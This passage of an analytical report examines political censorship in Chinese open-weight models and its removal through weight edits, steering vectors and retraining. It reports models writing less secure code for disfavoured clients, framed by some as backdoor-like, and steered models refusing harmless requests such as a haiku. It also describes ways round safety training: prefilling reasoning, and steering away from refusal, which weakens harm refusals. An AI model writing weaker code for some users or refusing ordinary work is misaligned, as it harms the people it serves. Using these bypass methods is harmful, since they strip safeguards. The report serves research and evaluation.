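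Multiverse measured censorship with an internal benchmark that combines Chinese political questions, other sensitive requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). It reports that the edited models' response rates moved closer to those of Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1. A combined rate would be hard to interpret, because answering more jailbreaks would raise it just as answering more political questions would, and only the latter is an improvement.

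Multiverse Computing also argues for changing the weights instead of adding a prompt or filter, because the censorship could otherwise "resurface unpredictably". But changing the weights did not prevent this in Perplexity's R1 1776, where the censorship came back after someone rounded them. Multiverse says it left the protections against harmful content in place. It could apparently have removed them too, since an abstract for a 2025 PyData conference talk on CompactifAI gives safety filters as an example of behaviour that the technique can remove or restore.

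### Interpretic's edit of Qwen3.8-27B

On 31 October 2026, Interpretic AI released an edited version of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 27 billion parameters. The company put Pan and Xu's 145 questions to both versions in Chinese and had a separate language model grade the replies for censorship. On the 113 questions that touched on sensitive politics, the grader counted 98 censored replies from the original (86.7%) and 4 from the edited version (3.5%), according to the anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), which summarizes Interpretic's model page.

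A fall from 98 to 4 is too large to be chance. Interpretic describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit", and its page links to no paper or code. Researchers have found internal signals that turn censorship up or down, and a weight edit could in principle disable such a signal permanently. Interpretic has not said that it did this.

The company also did not identify the grading model or say whether anyone checked its verdicts by hand. This matters more for recent models than for older ones that simply refused. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of questions about China to Chinese and other models for Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. DeepSeek's latest model often refused, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed the official position instead. A grader therefore has to decide when a fluent answer is slanted enough to count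 as censored. If the same grader judged both versions, its strictness would not explain the difference between them, but another grader might have produced quite different percentages.

Interpretic itself warns that a substantive answer may still be wrong. R1 1776, for example, gave a false biography of Qin Yongmin, and a test that looks only for censorship would have missed the error. Pan and Xu measured inaccuracy as well as refusals, so others could score the edited model's answers the same way.

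Interpretic tested the political questions only in Chinese. This was a more demanding test than English would have been, since all of Pan and Xu's models refused more often in Chinese. But success in Chinese doesn't guarantee the same result in English.

Six days later, Nous Research released its own modified version of the same Qwen model. *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes further post-training meant "to reinforce Western values". This goal is more ambitious than decensoring, because a model could stop reciting Beijing's positions without adopting anyone else's. Nous published the weights, its test of 803 prompts in seven categories of values, and the training data. Outsiders can therefore examine that data, which they could not do with Perplexity's R1 1776.

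Ozerov published his results before Interpretic and Nous released these models, but he tested some earlier fine-tuned versions of Qwen. They leaned less towards official Chinese positions than the original models, although he found that the original lean "can still creep out". The wording of his tests also affected the results. Telling a model that a company in the United States was using it generally made its answers less favourable to China, and requiring yes-or-no answers sometimes changed the results substantially.

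### R1's code for politically sensitive clients

Political training may also affect tasks unrelated to politics. In November 2025 the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned groups or places that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The company ran the downloaded weights itself, so DeepSeek's filters could not have affected the results.

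CrowdStrike researchers wrote 50 programming tasks for *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before any request. The plain version told R1 that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Others added a kind of organisation, a place or group, or both, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. None of these details was relevant to the tasks. The researchers ran every combination five times, for 30,250 prompts in all.

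With the plain instructions, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. According to Lawfare, that was competitive with Western open models, one of which had a rate of 16%. R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about 8 percentage points. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure.

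A language model judged how secure the code was. Compared with a person's scores for 85 of the same replies, it was 91% accurate at recognising vulnerable code. Its mistakes could have created the gap only if it judged code for sensitive clients more harshly than other code. The Tibet figure comes from only 250 replies, and CrowdStrike picked it as an example from 121 combinations, so it may overstate the usual effect. The effects of several sensitive groups in the same direction are more convincing.

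In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete web app for Uyghurs, with several sensitive terms in the prompt. R1 built a working app with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but the app never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. Apps for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

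R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It often planned the task in detail in its reasoning, sometimes after noting that the group was sensitive, and then answered with a one-line apology. In R1dacted, by contrast, R1 usually refused without reasoning first. CrowdStrike ran the bare weights, so R1 must have learned both patterns in training.

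CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code on purpose. It suggests emergent misalignment as the cause, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour unexpectedly changes its behaviour elsewhere. R1 might have learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and so written worse code whenever they appeared. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation.

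If it is right, training a model to discuss these groups normally might also improve the code it writes for them. Researchers could test this by running the same prompts on DeepSeek's 70B model and on Perplexity's retrained R1 1776 version of it, then comparing the code. CrowdStrike saw the same bias in the DeepSeek model, often in a more extreme form.

### Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind by Hirundo, which evaluates and modifies open-weight models for other organisations. Hirundo asked Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, one of Alibaba's coding models, to build a web service where people register, log in and store a private piece of text. Only the phrase in the system prompt that identified the client changed between requests.

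The task comes from BaxBench, a public benchmark from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar that runs each app and attacks it with ready-made exploits. Hirundo counted an app as exploitable if at least one attack succeeded, which is better evidence than another model's opinion of the code. Hirundo had the model build 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. Another 380 apps came from neutral prompts, half naming no client and half naming a football fan club. In a smaller set, the prompt also told the model to write secure code.

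| Problem | Client | Comparison client | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable | US defence contractor: 70% | Chinese defence contractor: 59% | 19% |
| Any user can read everyone's private text | Hong Kong democracy group: nearly half | Neutral: about a third | 28% |
| Exploitable despite security instructions | US defence contractor: 74% | Neutral: 59% | 27% |

Hirundo found all three differences statistically significant, but the evidence for the first is not overwhelming. If all 190 apps for each contractor are included, a simple calculation gives about a 1-in-40 chance of a gap that large when the client makes no difference.

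The effect may also be smaller for other tasks, clients and models. Hirundo first tried 11 tasks in a small sample and picked the one with the clearest gap, so the average gap across all kinds of programming is probably smaller. This choice would not have biased the results for that task if Hirundo generated new apps for the main experiment. Hirundo also chose the American and Hong Kong clients as extreme cases, and it tested only one model.

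An earlier study by the consultancy Booz Allen reported a much larger effect. It too varied only the client in the system prompt, using 27 combinations of organisation and place. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, the consultancy ran more than 2,800 trials in May 2026 on four Chinese models and one American one. Luria reports that three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when told it was for the US government, and that Qwen3-Coder's rate rose by 130%. Hirundo's relative increases of 19% to 28% come from a stricter measure and different comparisons, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain, even for this one model.

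For anyone deciding whether to use Qwen3-Coder, its general unreliability matters more than these gaps. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that even the Chinese contractor's apps failed more than half the time, so any user would need other security checks. Luria says most of the apps the model wrote would have been excluded from BaxBench's own rankings, which include only apps that pass a full test of whether they work. Hirundo instead counted any app that ran and let people register and log in.

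### The same test after unlearning

Hirundo then modified the model using what it calls behavioural unlearning, extra training that removes one behaviour from a model while keeping its other abilities. Such training usually makes the unwanted replies less likely and penalises changes to everything else. Hirundo gave the modified model the same prompts and ran the same attacks on its apps.

The unlearning greatly reduced political censorship, which Hirundo measured with CCPC-500, its own set of 500 questions. According to anoni.net, the original model gave censored, biased or propagandistic answers to 46.6% of them, and the modified model to 4.0%. Luria reports a larger drop, from 89.8% to 2.8%, for a general-purpose Qwen model that Hirundo had modified earlier. On ten other programming tasks, the modified Qwen3-Coder built working apps about as often as the original, and about as many of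 its apps were exploitable.

The three gaps in the security of its code were no longer statistically significant. Luria writes that they "disappeared", but the test can't show that. With 190 apps for each contractor, a gap could have lost significance by shrinking from the original 11 percentage points to nine. The size of each remaining gap, with its margin of error, would be more informative than whether it was significant.

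In a further comparison, the modified model still wrote significantly worse code for the US contractor than for a neutral client. According to anoni.net, Hirundo interprets this to mean that the kind of organisation now makes the difference instead of the country. This could have an innocent cause, such as a model writing more elaborate software for any defence contractor and so making more mistakes. But removing most of the political slant did not make the model treat all clients alike.

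Luria claims to have proved for the first time that the vulnerability is in the weights. Hirundo ran the model itself, so the weights are the only plausible source, but CrowdStrike had already run R1 in the same way. The newer and more interesting claim is that the weaker code comes from the model's political training. If Hirundo removed the political bias and the code gaps closed as a result, the two probably share a cause. But extra training of any kind might disturb a small effect like this one. Hirundo could test this by making a copy of Qwen3-Coder unlearn something unrelated to China. If the gaps shrank in that copy too, political training would be a less likely cause.

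Hirundo's wording also suggests more intent than its findings support. Luria calls the earlier results "early evidence of backdoors" and compares the model to a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until a trigger appears. According to anoni.net, Hirundo acknowledges in the appendix to the same post that the study can't establish whether anyone created the gap on purpose.

Hirundo and Interpretic both publish the modified models they tested. Hirundo also sells this kind of work, so it benefits if customers believe the problem is serious and solvable. As of 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no outside replication of either company's results and no response from the Qwen team.

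### Slant in routine work

Some slant in ordinary tasks is easier to see than a security flaw. Ozerov found that models helping with other work sometimes added official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI's latest image model did this too, so the problem is not limited to models from China. The Chinese models' slant usually weakened when he ran them inside coding-agent software, which suggests that chat results may not carry over to other uses.

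Hirundo has since tested models on another kind of routine work, deciding what a company's other AI systems may answer, search for or do. Companies use decision models for this, small models that return a quick verdict instead of a written answer. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, tested 17 decision models that various companies had built on Qwen, using 496 pairs of requests. One request in each pair was about China, and the other was about a comparable event, person or group elsewhere. Each model rated how much a request deserved restriction, from 0 to 100.

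Perplexity's pplx-decider-v1.2 rated the requests about China 16 points higher on average. It was built on Qwen3.8-27B, the model that Interpretic edited. Perplexity had decensored R1 in 2025, but in 2026 it was distributing a model that, by Hirundo's measure, treated questions about China with extra suspicion. OpenAI's equivalent had a gap of −0.2 points. Google's had a gap of 5.1 points, so a model can have a moderate gap without being built on Qwen.

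Leybovich attributes the bias to Qwen rather than to the other companies' training data. His figures suggest the later training matters too. Two of the models started from the same small version of Qwen, yet one had a gap of 1.3 points and the other had a gap of 11 points. Among the models built on Qwen3.8-27B, the gaps ranged from about 10 to 23 points.

Hirundo added a small update to the Qwen part of each model to remove its restrictions on China. This reduced the gap by 46% to 82% in 16 of the 17 models, and the other had almost no gap to begin with. Accuracy on a public benchmark of 110,520 requests changed by less than a point. The bias generally fell least in the largest models. Perplexity's fell from 16 points to 4.8, slightly below Google's. The bias of a model called d3 fell from 23.1 to 9.7, which was still almost twice Google's.

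## An internal signal that turns censorship up or down

Multiverse and Interpretic have not explained how they found the weights they edited, but other researchers have published more about what happens inside a censoring model. Their main method changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes from each prompt, without changing its weights, which are the same for every prompt.

### How a steering vector works

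A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, for example, has 28 layers that each produce 3,584 activations per token. To find a steering vector for refusal, researchers run many prompts through a model and sort them by whether it refuses or answers. They then subtract the average activations for the answered prompts from the average for the refused ones. The resulting vector points from a typical answered prompt to a typical refused one.

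Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, use a refined version that gives more weight to prompts the model clearly refuses or clearly answers. They then measure how far a new prompt points towards refusal:

projection = (h − h₀) · v

Here h is the activation at the prompt's last token, v is the steering vector scaled to a length of 1, and h₀ is the average activation for borderline prompts, where the model leans towards neither refusing nor answering. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. A positive projection points towards refusal and a negative one towards an answer.

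To steer the model, they replace h with a new activation:

new h = h − (projection × v) + (λ × k × v)

The subtraction removes the refusal signal the prompt produced, and the last term adds back an amount that the user controls with the coefficient λ. The number k is roughly the projection of a prompt that the model is certain to refuse. If k is 10 and a question has a projection of 8, setting λ to +1 moves the projection to 10, 0 moves it to the neutral point, and −1 moves it to −10. A positive λ makes refusal more likely, and a negative λ makes it less likely. In principle, the rest of the activation stays the same, including the information about what the question was.

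### Making models refuse harmless requests

Cyberey and Evans first built refusal vectors from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, not political ones. They then steered eight small open-weight models at +1 while giving them 300 harmless instructions. A separate moderation model estimated the probability that each reply was a refusal. These are the averages for five of the models:

| Model | No steering | Steering at +1 |
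|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.01 | 0.47 |

The method also works on Llama and Google's Gemma, which are American models, so it doesn't depend on Chinese training. Its strength varies between models. A coefficient of +1 is supposed to guarantee refusal in every model, but Llama-2-7B still answered about half the time.

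Steering toward refusal could produce absurd results. When Cyberey and Evans asked Llama-2-7B for a haiku and steered it at +1, it refused on the grounds that it could not promote violence, hate or discrimination. At +0.8 it responded that it could not write a haiku, then wrote one. Someone who wanted a model to avoid a few political subjects would need a more selective method. Steering away from refusal also weakens refusals of harmful requests, so the method can undo safety training as well as censorship.

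### From the official line to a case for independence

R1 tends to skip its reasoning on political questions, and Cyberey and Evans built a second vector to control this habit. They used the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which often does the same. The vector points from prompts where the model tends to start reasoning to prompts where it tends to close its reasoning at once, so a negative coefficient makes the model more likely to reason.

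One of their prompts asked for persuasive talking points to convince the world that Taiwan should break from China:

| Coefficient | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | None | Calls Taiwan an inalienable part of China and opposes independence |
| −0.5 | Present, but repeats the official history | Mentions Taiwan's economic strength, then proposes making it a special province of China |
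| −1.5 | Present | Argues for independence and treats Taiwan as an independent nation |

The change is striking, but the last answer is unreliable. Its reasoning includes the false claim that Taiwan gained international recognition as an independent nation in 1971. That year, the United Nations transferred China's seat from Taiwan's government to the government in Beijing. The prompt also asked for a one-sided case, so the steered model may have been following instructions. A neutral question about Taiwan's status would better test whether its position had changed.

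Other examples have similar problems. Without steering, the model refused to explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989. With steering at −1.6, it described the protests and the government's use of force, but wrongly said the protests started on that date. They had started in April. When Cyberey and Evans asked for code words to mock Xi Jinping as Winnie the Pooh, steering at −1.5 restored the model's reasoning, but it still refused. It answered only at −2.5, with baking jokes based on the mistaken idea that Pooh is a baker.

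### Does skipping the reasoning cause the refusal?

The Pooh example makes it unclear whether skipped reasoning causes refusals or only accompanies them. In R1dacted, starting R1's reasoning for it usually brought back full answers, which suggests that skipping the reasoning does cause refusals. But the added words also gave R1 a cooperative opening, which may have mattered more than the reasoning itself.

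For *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager and colleagues tested how well skipped reasoning identifies refusals in DeepSeek's 70B model. They collected 300 responses, half of them refusals. Recall, the share of refusals with skipped reasoning, was 0.96, but precision, the share of responses with skipped reasoning that were refusals, was only 0.60. These figures imply that the model skipped its reasoning in 144 of the 150 refusals and about 96 of the 150 other responses. Some of these non-refusals were short, harmless answers, and others were longer answers that followed the official Chinese position.

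The researchers then forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions that it normally answered. It refused three of them, including one about types of tea and where they come from. Skipping the reasoning is not enough by itself to cause a refusal. It might still matter for sensitive questions, which this experiment did not include.

Rager and colleagues nevertheless argue that skipping reasoning makes the model more likely to refuse, even on harmless questions. Their evidence comes from logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. They subtracted the score for "Okay" from the score for "Sorry", a common start to a refusal. They calculated this difference after forced skipping and after normal reasoning, then divided the first result by the second. The ratio was 3.43, with a reported spread of 1.21, and they interpret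 any value above one as a greater tendency to refuse.

That is only correct if the difference after normal reasoning is positive. The same ratio can mean opposite things:

| "Sorry" minus "Okay" after normal reasoning | After skipped reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | +6.86 | "Sorry" gains on "Okay" |
| −2 | −6.86 | "Sorry" falls further behind "Okay" |

The main text does not report the sign of the difference between the scores for "Sorry" and "Okay", so the ratio alone neither supports the paper's conclusion nor counts against it. "Sorry" might have the lower score, since the model normally answered these questions, and the ratio would then count against the conclusion. But "Sorry" could also have the higher score, because "Okay" may be an unusual way to begin an answer once the reasoning is finished. Subtracting one difference from the other, instead of dividing, would have avoided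 the problem.

Evidence from other models also suggests that skipped reasoning is not the main cause of the censorship. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that turning reasoning on did not significantly change how honestly Qwen3-32B answered sensitive questions. CrowdStrike also saw R1 plan a programming task in detail and then refuse it. DeepSeek may have trained R1 on stock replies with empty reasoning, which would teach it to skip reasoning and to give stock replies without either habit causing the other.

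### One direction or several

If a single direction controlled political refusals, steering along it should be able to increase or reduce them on many topics. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025), by three Multiverse employees, reports much of this in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. Steering with a negative coefficient reduced refusals on 340 prompts about Chinese politics from 92.35% to 23.82%. The judge, another language model, counted propaganda and evasion as refusals, so switching from apologies to official slogans would not have lowered the rate. Most other abilities barely changed, but the score on a set of engineering questions fell from about 77% to 68%.

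The researchers also used the vector, which was learned mainly from Chinese politics, to make the model refuse more questions about politics in other countries, such as whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing. They raised the refusal rate on these questions from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on general requests, and to 72% with a modest effect. When they pushed the rate towards 100%, the model refused most general requests too.

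A single direction inside a model can combine thousands of dimensions, just as north-east on a map combines north and east. So when García-Ferrero and colleagues argue that refusal does not lie along one direction because their vector has sizeable values in many of the model's dimensions, their conclusion does not follow. A stronger objection to the single-direction view would be that different topics need different vectors.

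*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, a vector built from prompts about Tiananmen reduced refusals on that subject from 100% to zero. A vector built from eight subjects only reduced refusals across a wider set of prompts from 23.6% to about 18%. Vectors seem to be specific to each model. When Frank applied Qwen3-8B's political vector to GLM-4-9B, a model from another Chinese company, refusals only fell from five in 48 to four in 48.

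The answers that replaced Qwen3-8B's refusals were usually wrong. Of 96 answers, 39% described a different event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, another 20% gave a wrong date, and only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that this model stores its political signal and its factual knowledge together, so removing the signal damages the knowledge.

The strength of the steering may also have caused the errors. Frank's formula subtracts a multiple of the political signal. A multiple of 1 would remove the signal exactly, but Frank used multiples from 2 to 20. A multiple of 8, for example, reverses the signal and makes it seven times as large. Similar steering with a safety vector produced no wrong events, so strength is probably not the whole explanation. Still, the errors do not show that weaker steering would fail.

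Another team got more truthful answers from the same model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a program to break down the activations of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B into features, directions that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Some features could describe only one of the two models. The researchers called one of Qwen's "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused a question about Tiananmen Square. It gave propaganda when they turned the feature up and a franker answer when they turned it down.

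This control adds pro-government claims about China, even when the prompt is about another country. The one that García-Ferrero and colleagues found adds refusals instead, and its effect spreads to British politics. The team found the broad feature in every training run, and found a similar one in a Qwen model distilled from R1-0528. They also found separate features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and China's position on "debt trap" diplomacy, the accusation that it uses loans to gain power over poorer countries. These narrower features appeared in only two of three training runs, so the evidence for them is weaker. Llama had a feature that made it assert American superiority.

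In *How Alignment Routes* (2026), Frank looked for the parts of Qwen3-8B that turn recognition of a sensitive topic into a refusal, focusing on attention heads, which pass information between tokens. One head in the middle of the model seemed to start the process, and later heads strengthened its signal. When Frank disabled the first head, five of the six later heads tested contributed less. But replacing the first head's activation on a sensitive prompt with its activation on a matching harmless one closed only about 1% of the gap between the model's responses to the two prompts. So no single component seems to produce refusals, even if a single vector can control them.

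### Knowledge and political outlook

Steering, like the prompting in R1dacted, adds no facts, so any correct details must come from the model's training. Casademunt and colleagues found evidence for this without using steering. Their Qwen3 models sometimes answered correctly on subjects where they usually gave false answers. When asked to judge whether their own answers were true, the models did almost as well as an uncensored model.

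Another experiment traces the difference to post-training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) took a version of Qwen2.5 that had only been pretrained and trained it on harmless text to imitate the activations of the finished chat model. The imitation carried over to other subjects but failed on politically sensitive questions about China. The same procedure left no such gap between two versions of Llama 2. This suggests that Alibaba's post-training changed how Qwen processes these questions in particular, although it doesn't show whether Alibaba intended all of that change.

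A failure to recover an answer is harder to interpret. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) reports that steering Qwen3-4B-Base with 30 combinations of layer and strength recovered none of five facts. The model may not have known them, or the steering vector may have been wrong. The model had also only been pretrained, so it may have had no trained refusal for steering to remove.

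Finding a direction that separates political prompts from ordinary ones is weak evidence that the direction affects what the model writes. Frank trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups by their activations, and it was right every time. It was equally accurate at separating food from technology, and even prompts with randomly shuffled labels. With thousands of dimensions and only 48 prompts, some direction will divide almost any two groups. Steering is a better test because it shows whether moving along the direction changes the model's output.

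A direction that controls refusals might have little effect on a model's other political behaviour. Two newer Qwen models refused none of Frank's 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese, yet an AI judge gave their answers the highest possible score for pro-government slant. A direction that only prevented refusals would not reduce the slant in models like these. The sample is small, though, and AI judges in the same study found political evasion two to three times as often as human judges did.

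To show that a model's whole political outlook lies along a single direction, researchers would have to steer the model along it and find that answers on religion, labour rights, press freedom and foreign policy all shifted together. The separate features for Taiwan and Hong Kong suggest that at least some of the model's positions can shift independently.

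## Microsoft and Huawei retrain the same model towards different rules

Steering a model away from refusal weakens its safety training along with its censorship. Training on examples can be more selective, because the developer chooses which requests to pair with answers and which with refusals. In 2025 Microsoft trained R1 to discuss Chinese politics more freely and to refuse harmful requests more often. Huawei and Zhejiang University trained the same original model to be stricter about both political topics and harmful requests.

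R1 would not discuss Tiananmen Square but often helped with requests that most developers train their models to decline, so it could be retrained to refuse less or to refuse more. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rates the model's safety as moderate, about level with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. An outside study, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), found that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe prompts, and it reported some evidence that R1 was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3.

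### R1 as its own teacher

GitHub (2025), Microsoft's code-sharing site, began offering Microsoft's version, MAI-DS-R1, to developers on 17 April 2025. The model's public description, *MAI-DS-R1*, lists about 350,000 examples in many languages on topics where people had reported bias. Microsoft added 110,000 examples on safety and "non-compliance" from the public training data of Tulu 3, the small open model that Rager and colleagues used to check their search for refusals. The total is more than eleven times the 40,000 prompts Perplexity used for R1 1776.

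Microsoft made the political examples by gathering keywords on blocked topics, turning them into questions and translating the questions into other languages. R1 and some of Microsoft's internal models then wrote the reasoning and answers. R1 probably wrote most of them, because the public description mentions only R1 at this stage, for both sets of data.

Microsoft doesn't explain how it got uncensored answers from R1, a censored model, but it may not have been hard. Writing the start of R1's reasoning for it, as Naseh and colleagues did, usually produces full answers, and R1 answered nearly a third of Microsoft's test prompts without such help. Microsoft could also have asked repeatedly and discarded the template answers.

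Training R1 on answers it wrote itself teaches it few new facts and mostly makes it reliably give answers it could already give under the right conditions. Training text in the model's own style may also do less damage to its other abilities. *RealSafe-R1* makes this argument about a similar project, in which R1 wrote 15,000 examples of safety-conscious reasoning under explicit instructions to refuse. Models distilled from R1 became safer after training on these examples and kept their ability to reason.

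R1's mistakes and biases also end up in the training examples. A question about Xinjiang might get a long, well-reasoned answer that still favours the Chinese government's account, and training on it would reinforce that bias. Microsoft does not describe any check for this.

R1's responses may not be good training data for safety either. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues) found that training reasoning models on R1's safe responses did not make them much safer, and identified five risky patterns that contributed to the failure. Microsoft nevertheless reports a large improvement but has not published enough detail to show why.

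### Microsoft's results on blocked topics

Microsoft tested the original R1, Perplexity's R1 1776 and its own model on the same prompts:

| Test | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered prompts on blocked topics | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Relevance of those answers (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled in the answer | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled in the reasoning | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |
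| School mathematics in English | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| School mathematics in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.7% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 53.1% | 48.4% | 63.2% |

The first two rows come from about 3,300 prompts in 11 languages. Microsoft mistakenly writes in its summary of the results that MAI-DS-R1 "blocked 99.3% of samples". Microsoft defines the figure as the share of previously blocked prompts that the model now answers, and the results table labels it "% uncensored".

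The difference between 99.1% and 99.3% is about seven prompts, so the two retrained models performed about equally. R1's 30.7% is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's definition, because R1 should have answered none of the prompts it had previously blocked. Microsoft may have chosen topics that R1 usually censors and not checked every prompt, or R1's replies may vary from one attempt to the next.

The larger difference is in relevance, which Microsoft added to catch uncensored answers that don't address the question. R1 1776 apparently strayed from the question more often. However, it is unclear how Microsoft scored censored replies. If R1's censored replies had scored zero, its average could not have exceeded 1.23, which is 30.7% of the maximum score of 4. R1 scored 1.68, so either Microsoft left censored replies out of the average or they earned some points, as a reply reciting the official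 position on Taiwan could for being on topic.

Microsoft did not measure whether the answers were true. Naseh and colleagues' judges preferred R1's answers to R1 1776's for accuracy. That result would favour a model trained on R1's answers, but the comparison did not include Microsoft's model.

Microsoft's figure for R1 1776 also appears to conflict with China Media Project's finding that the model's Chinese answers were "largely unaltered". If Microsoft divided its prompts evenly among the languages, about 300 were in Chinese. R1 1776 left only about 30 prompts unanswered across all 11 languages, so it would have answered at least 90% of the Chinese ones. Either Microsoft tested a less censored copy than the one on Perplexity's free service, or its test counted some slanted answers as uncensored.

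### Harmful requests

Microsoft tested how the models handle harmful requests with 320 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection that covers topics including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation, harassment and copyright. R1 complied with 141 of the requests, R1 1776 with 154 and MAI-DS-R1 with 67. MAI-DS-R1 was also safer than the other two in its written reasoning, where anyone running the weights could read harmful details as easily as in the final answer.

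More than half of the improvement comes from copyright requests. R1 complied with 60 of the 80 requests to reproduce protected text, and MAI-DS-R1 with 21. Without those requests, the compliance rate still fell from about 34% to 19%. On chemical and biological topics, R1 complied with 15 of 42 requests and MAI-DS-R1 with 6. The drop was smaller on cybercrime, from 27 of 52 requests to 20.

These rates depend heavily on the procedure. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had earlier reported that all 50 HarmBench prompts they tried succeeded against R1. Microsoft's 44% for the same model is useful for comparing the three versions, but not for estimating how R1 would respond to a determined attacker.

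After a single round of training, R1 answered far more political questions and far fewer harmful ones, so the same training can remove some refusals while adding others. If R1 had one general tendency to refuse, and training could only raise or lower it, the two answer rates should have moved in the same direction.

R1 1776 roughly shows the effect of decensoring alone, because Perplexity's training examples were about politics. It complied with 13 more harmful requests than R1, a difference of four percentage points that could easily be chance. Eight of the 13 involved misinformation, the category closest to political argument, so Perplexity's training may have made the model more willing to write one-sided political text. On this evidence, removing the censorship did little to weaken R1's other refusals, and Microsoft's extra safety examples are probably why MAI-DS-R1 did so much better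 than both models.

Confirming this would require another experiment. Microsoft could have trained one copy of R1 on only the political examples and another on only the safety examples, then compared both with the finished model. Perplexity's R1 1776 only approximates the copy trained on political examples, because Perplexity used different questions and answers and much less data.

Microsoft also doesn't report how often MAI-DS-R1 refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Training on many refusals can make a model overcautious, and none of the published tests measures this directly.

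### The cost to R1's other abilities

The three models score within a point or two of one another on most ordinary benchmarks. The clearest exception is school mathematics in Chinese, where R1 1776 solved 21 fewer of the 250 problems than the original, a drop of more than eight points that is unlikely to be chance. It lost almost nothing on the English versions of the same problems, so Perplexity's training seems to have disturbed how the model works in Chinese rather than its mathematical ability.

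MAI-DS-R1 scored slightly higher than R1 on the Chinese problems. Its training examples covered many languages and contained R1's own reasoning. Either could have prevented a loss, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The comparison also comes from a competitor of Perplexity, but the loss is large enough to make it hard to dismiss.

MAI-DS-R1 may have gained ten points on LiveCodeBench because it reasoned more briefly. Microsoft limited each answer to 8,000 tokens, and a model that reasons at length can reach that limit before it writes any code. The gain is therefore probably not evidence that political training improves programming. On a related code-generation test, MAI-DS-R1 scored 69.2% against R1's 70.0%.

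### Huawei's DeepSeek-R1-Safe

Huawei announced its own version of R1, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, on 18 September 2025, during its annual conference in Shanghai. It developed the model with Zhejiang University, where DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng studied. According to a Reuters report by Baptista, neither DeepSeek nor Liang appeared to be involved. Huawei trained the model on 1,000 of its Ascend chips, so the project also demonstrated its hardware. Some English-language coverage misreported this as a chip called the "Ascend 1000".

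According to the project's code repository, Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* ("framework"), the developers built a set of safety examples, trained R1 on them, applied reinforcement learning, and tested the result for safety and general ability. The reinforcement learning included RLHF, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to determine which answers become more likely. Microsoft describes only training on examples.

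The examples are in Chinese and English. They draw on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values", presumably the Core Socialist Values in the Chinese rules. Each has a safe reply, and some or all include written reasoning about safety. The repository does not give the total number of examples or the number that concern politics.

Starting the original R1's reasoning for it could get it to answer questions it would otherwise refuse. This should be harder with a model that has learned to write out its reasoning before refusing, but nobody has published a test of this on DeepSeek-R1-Safe.

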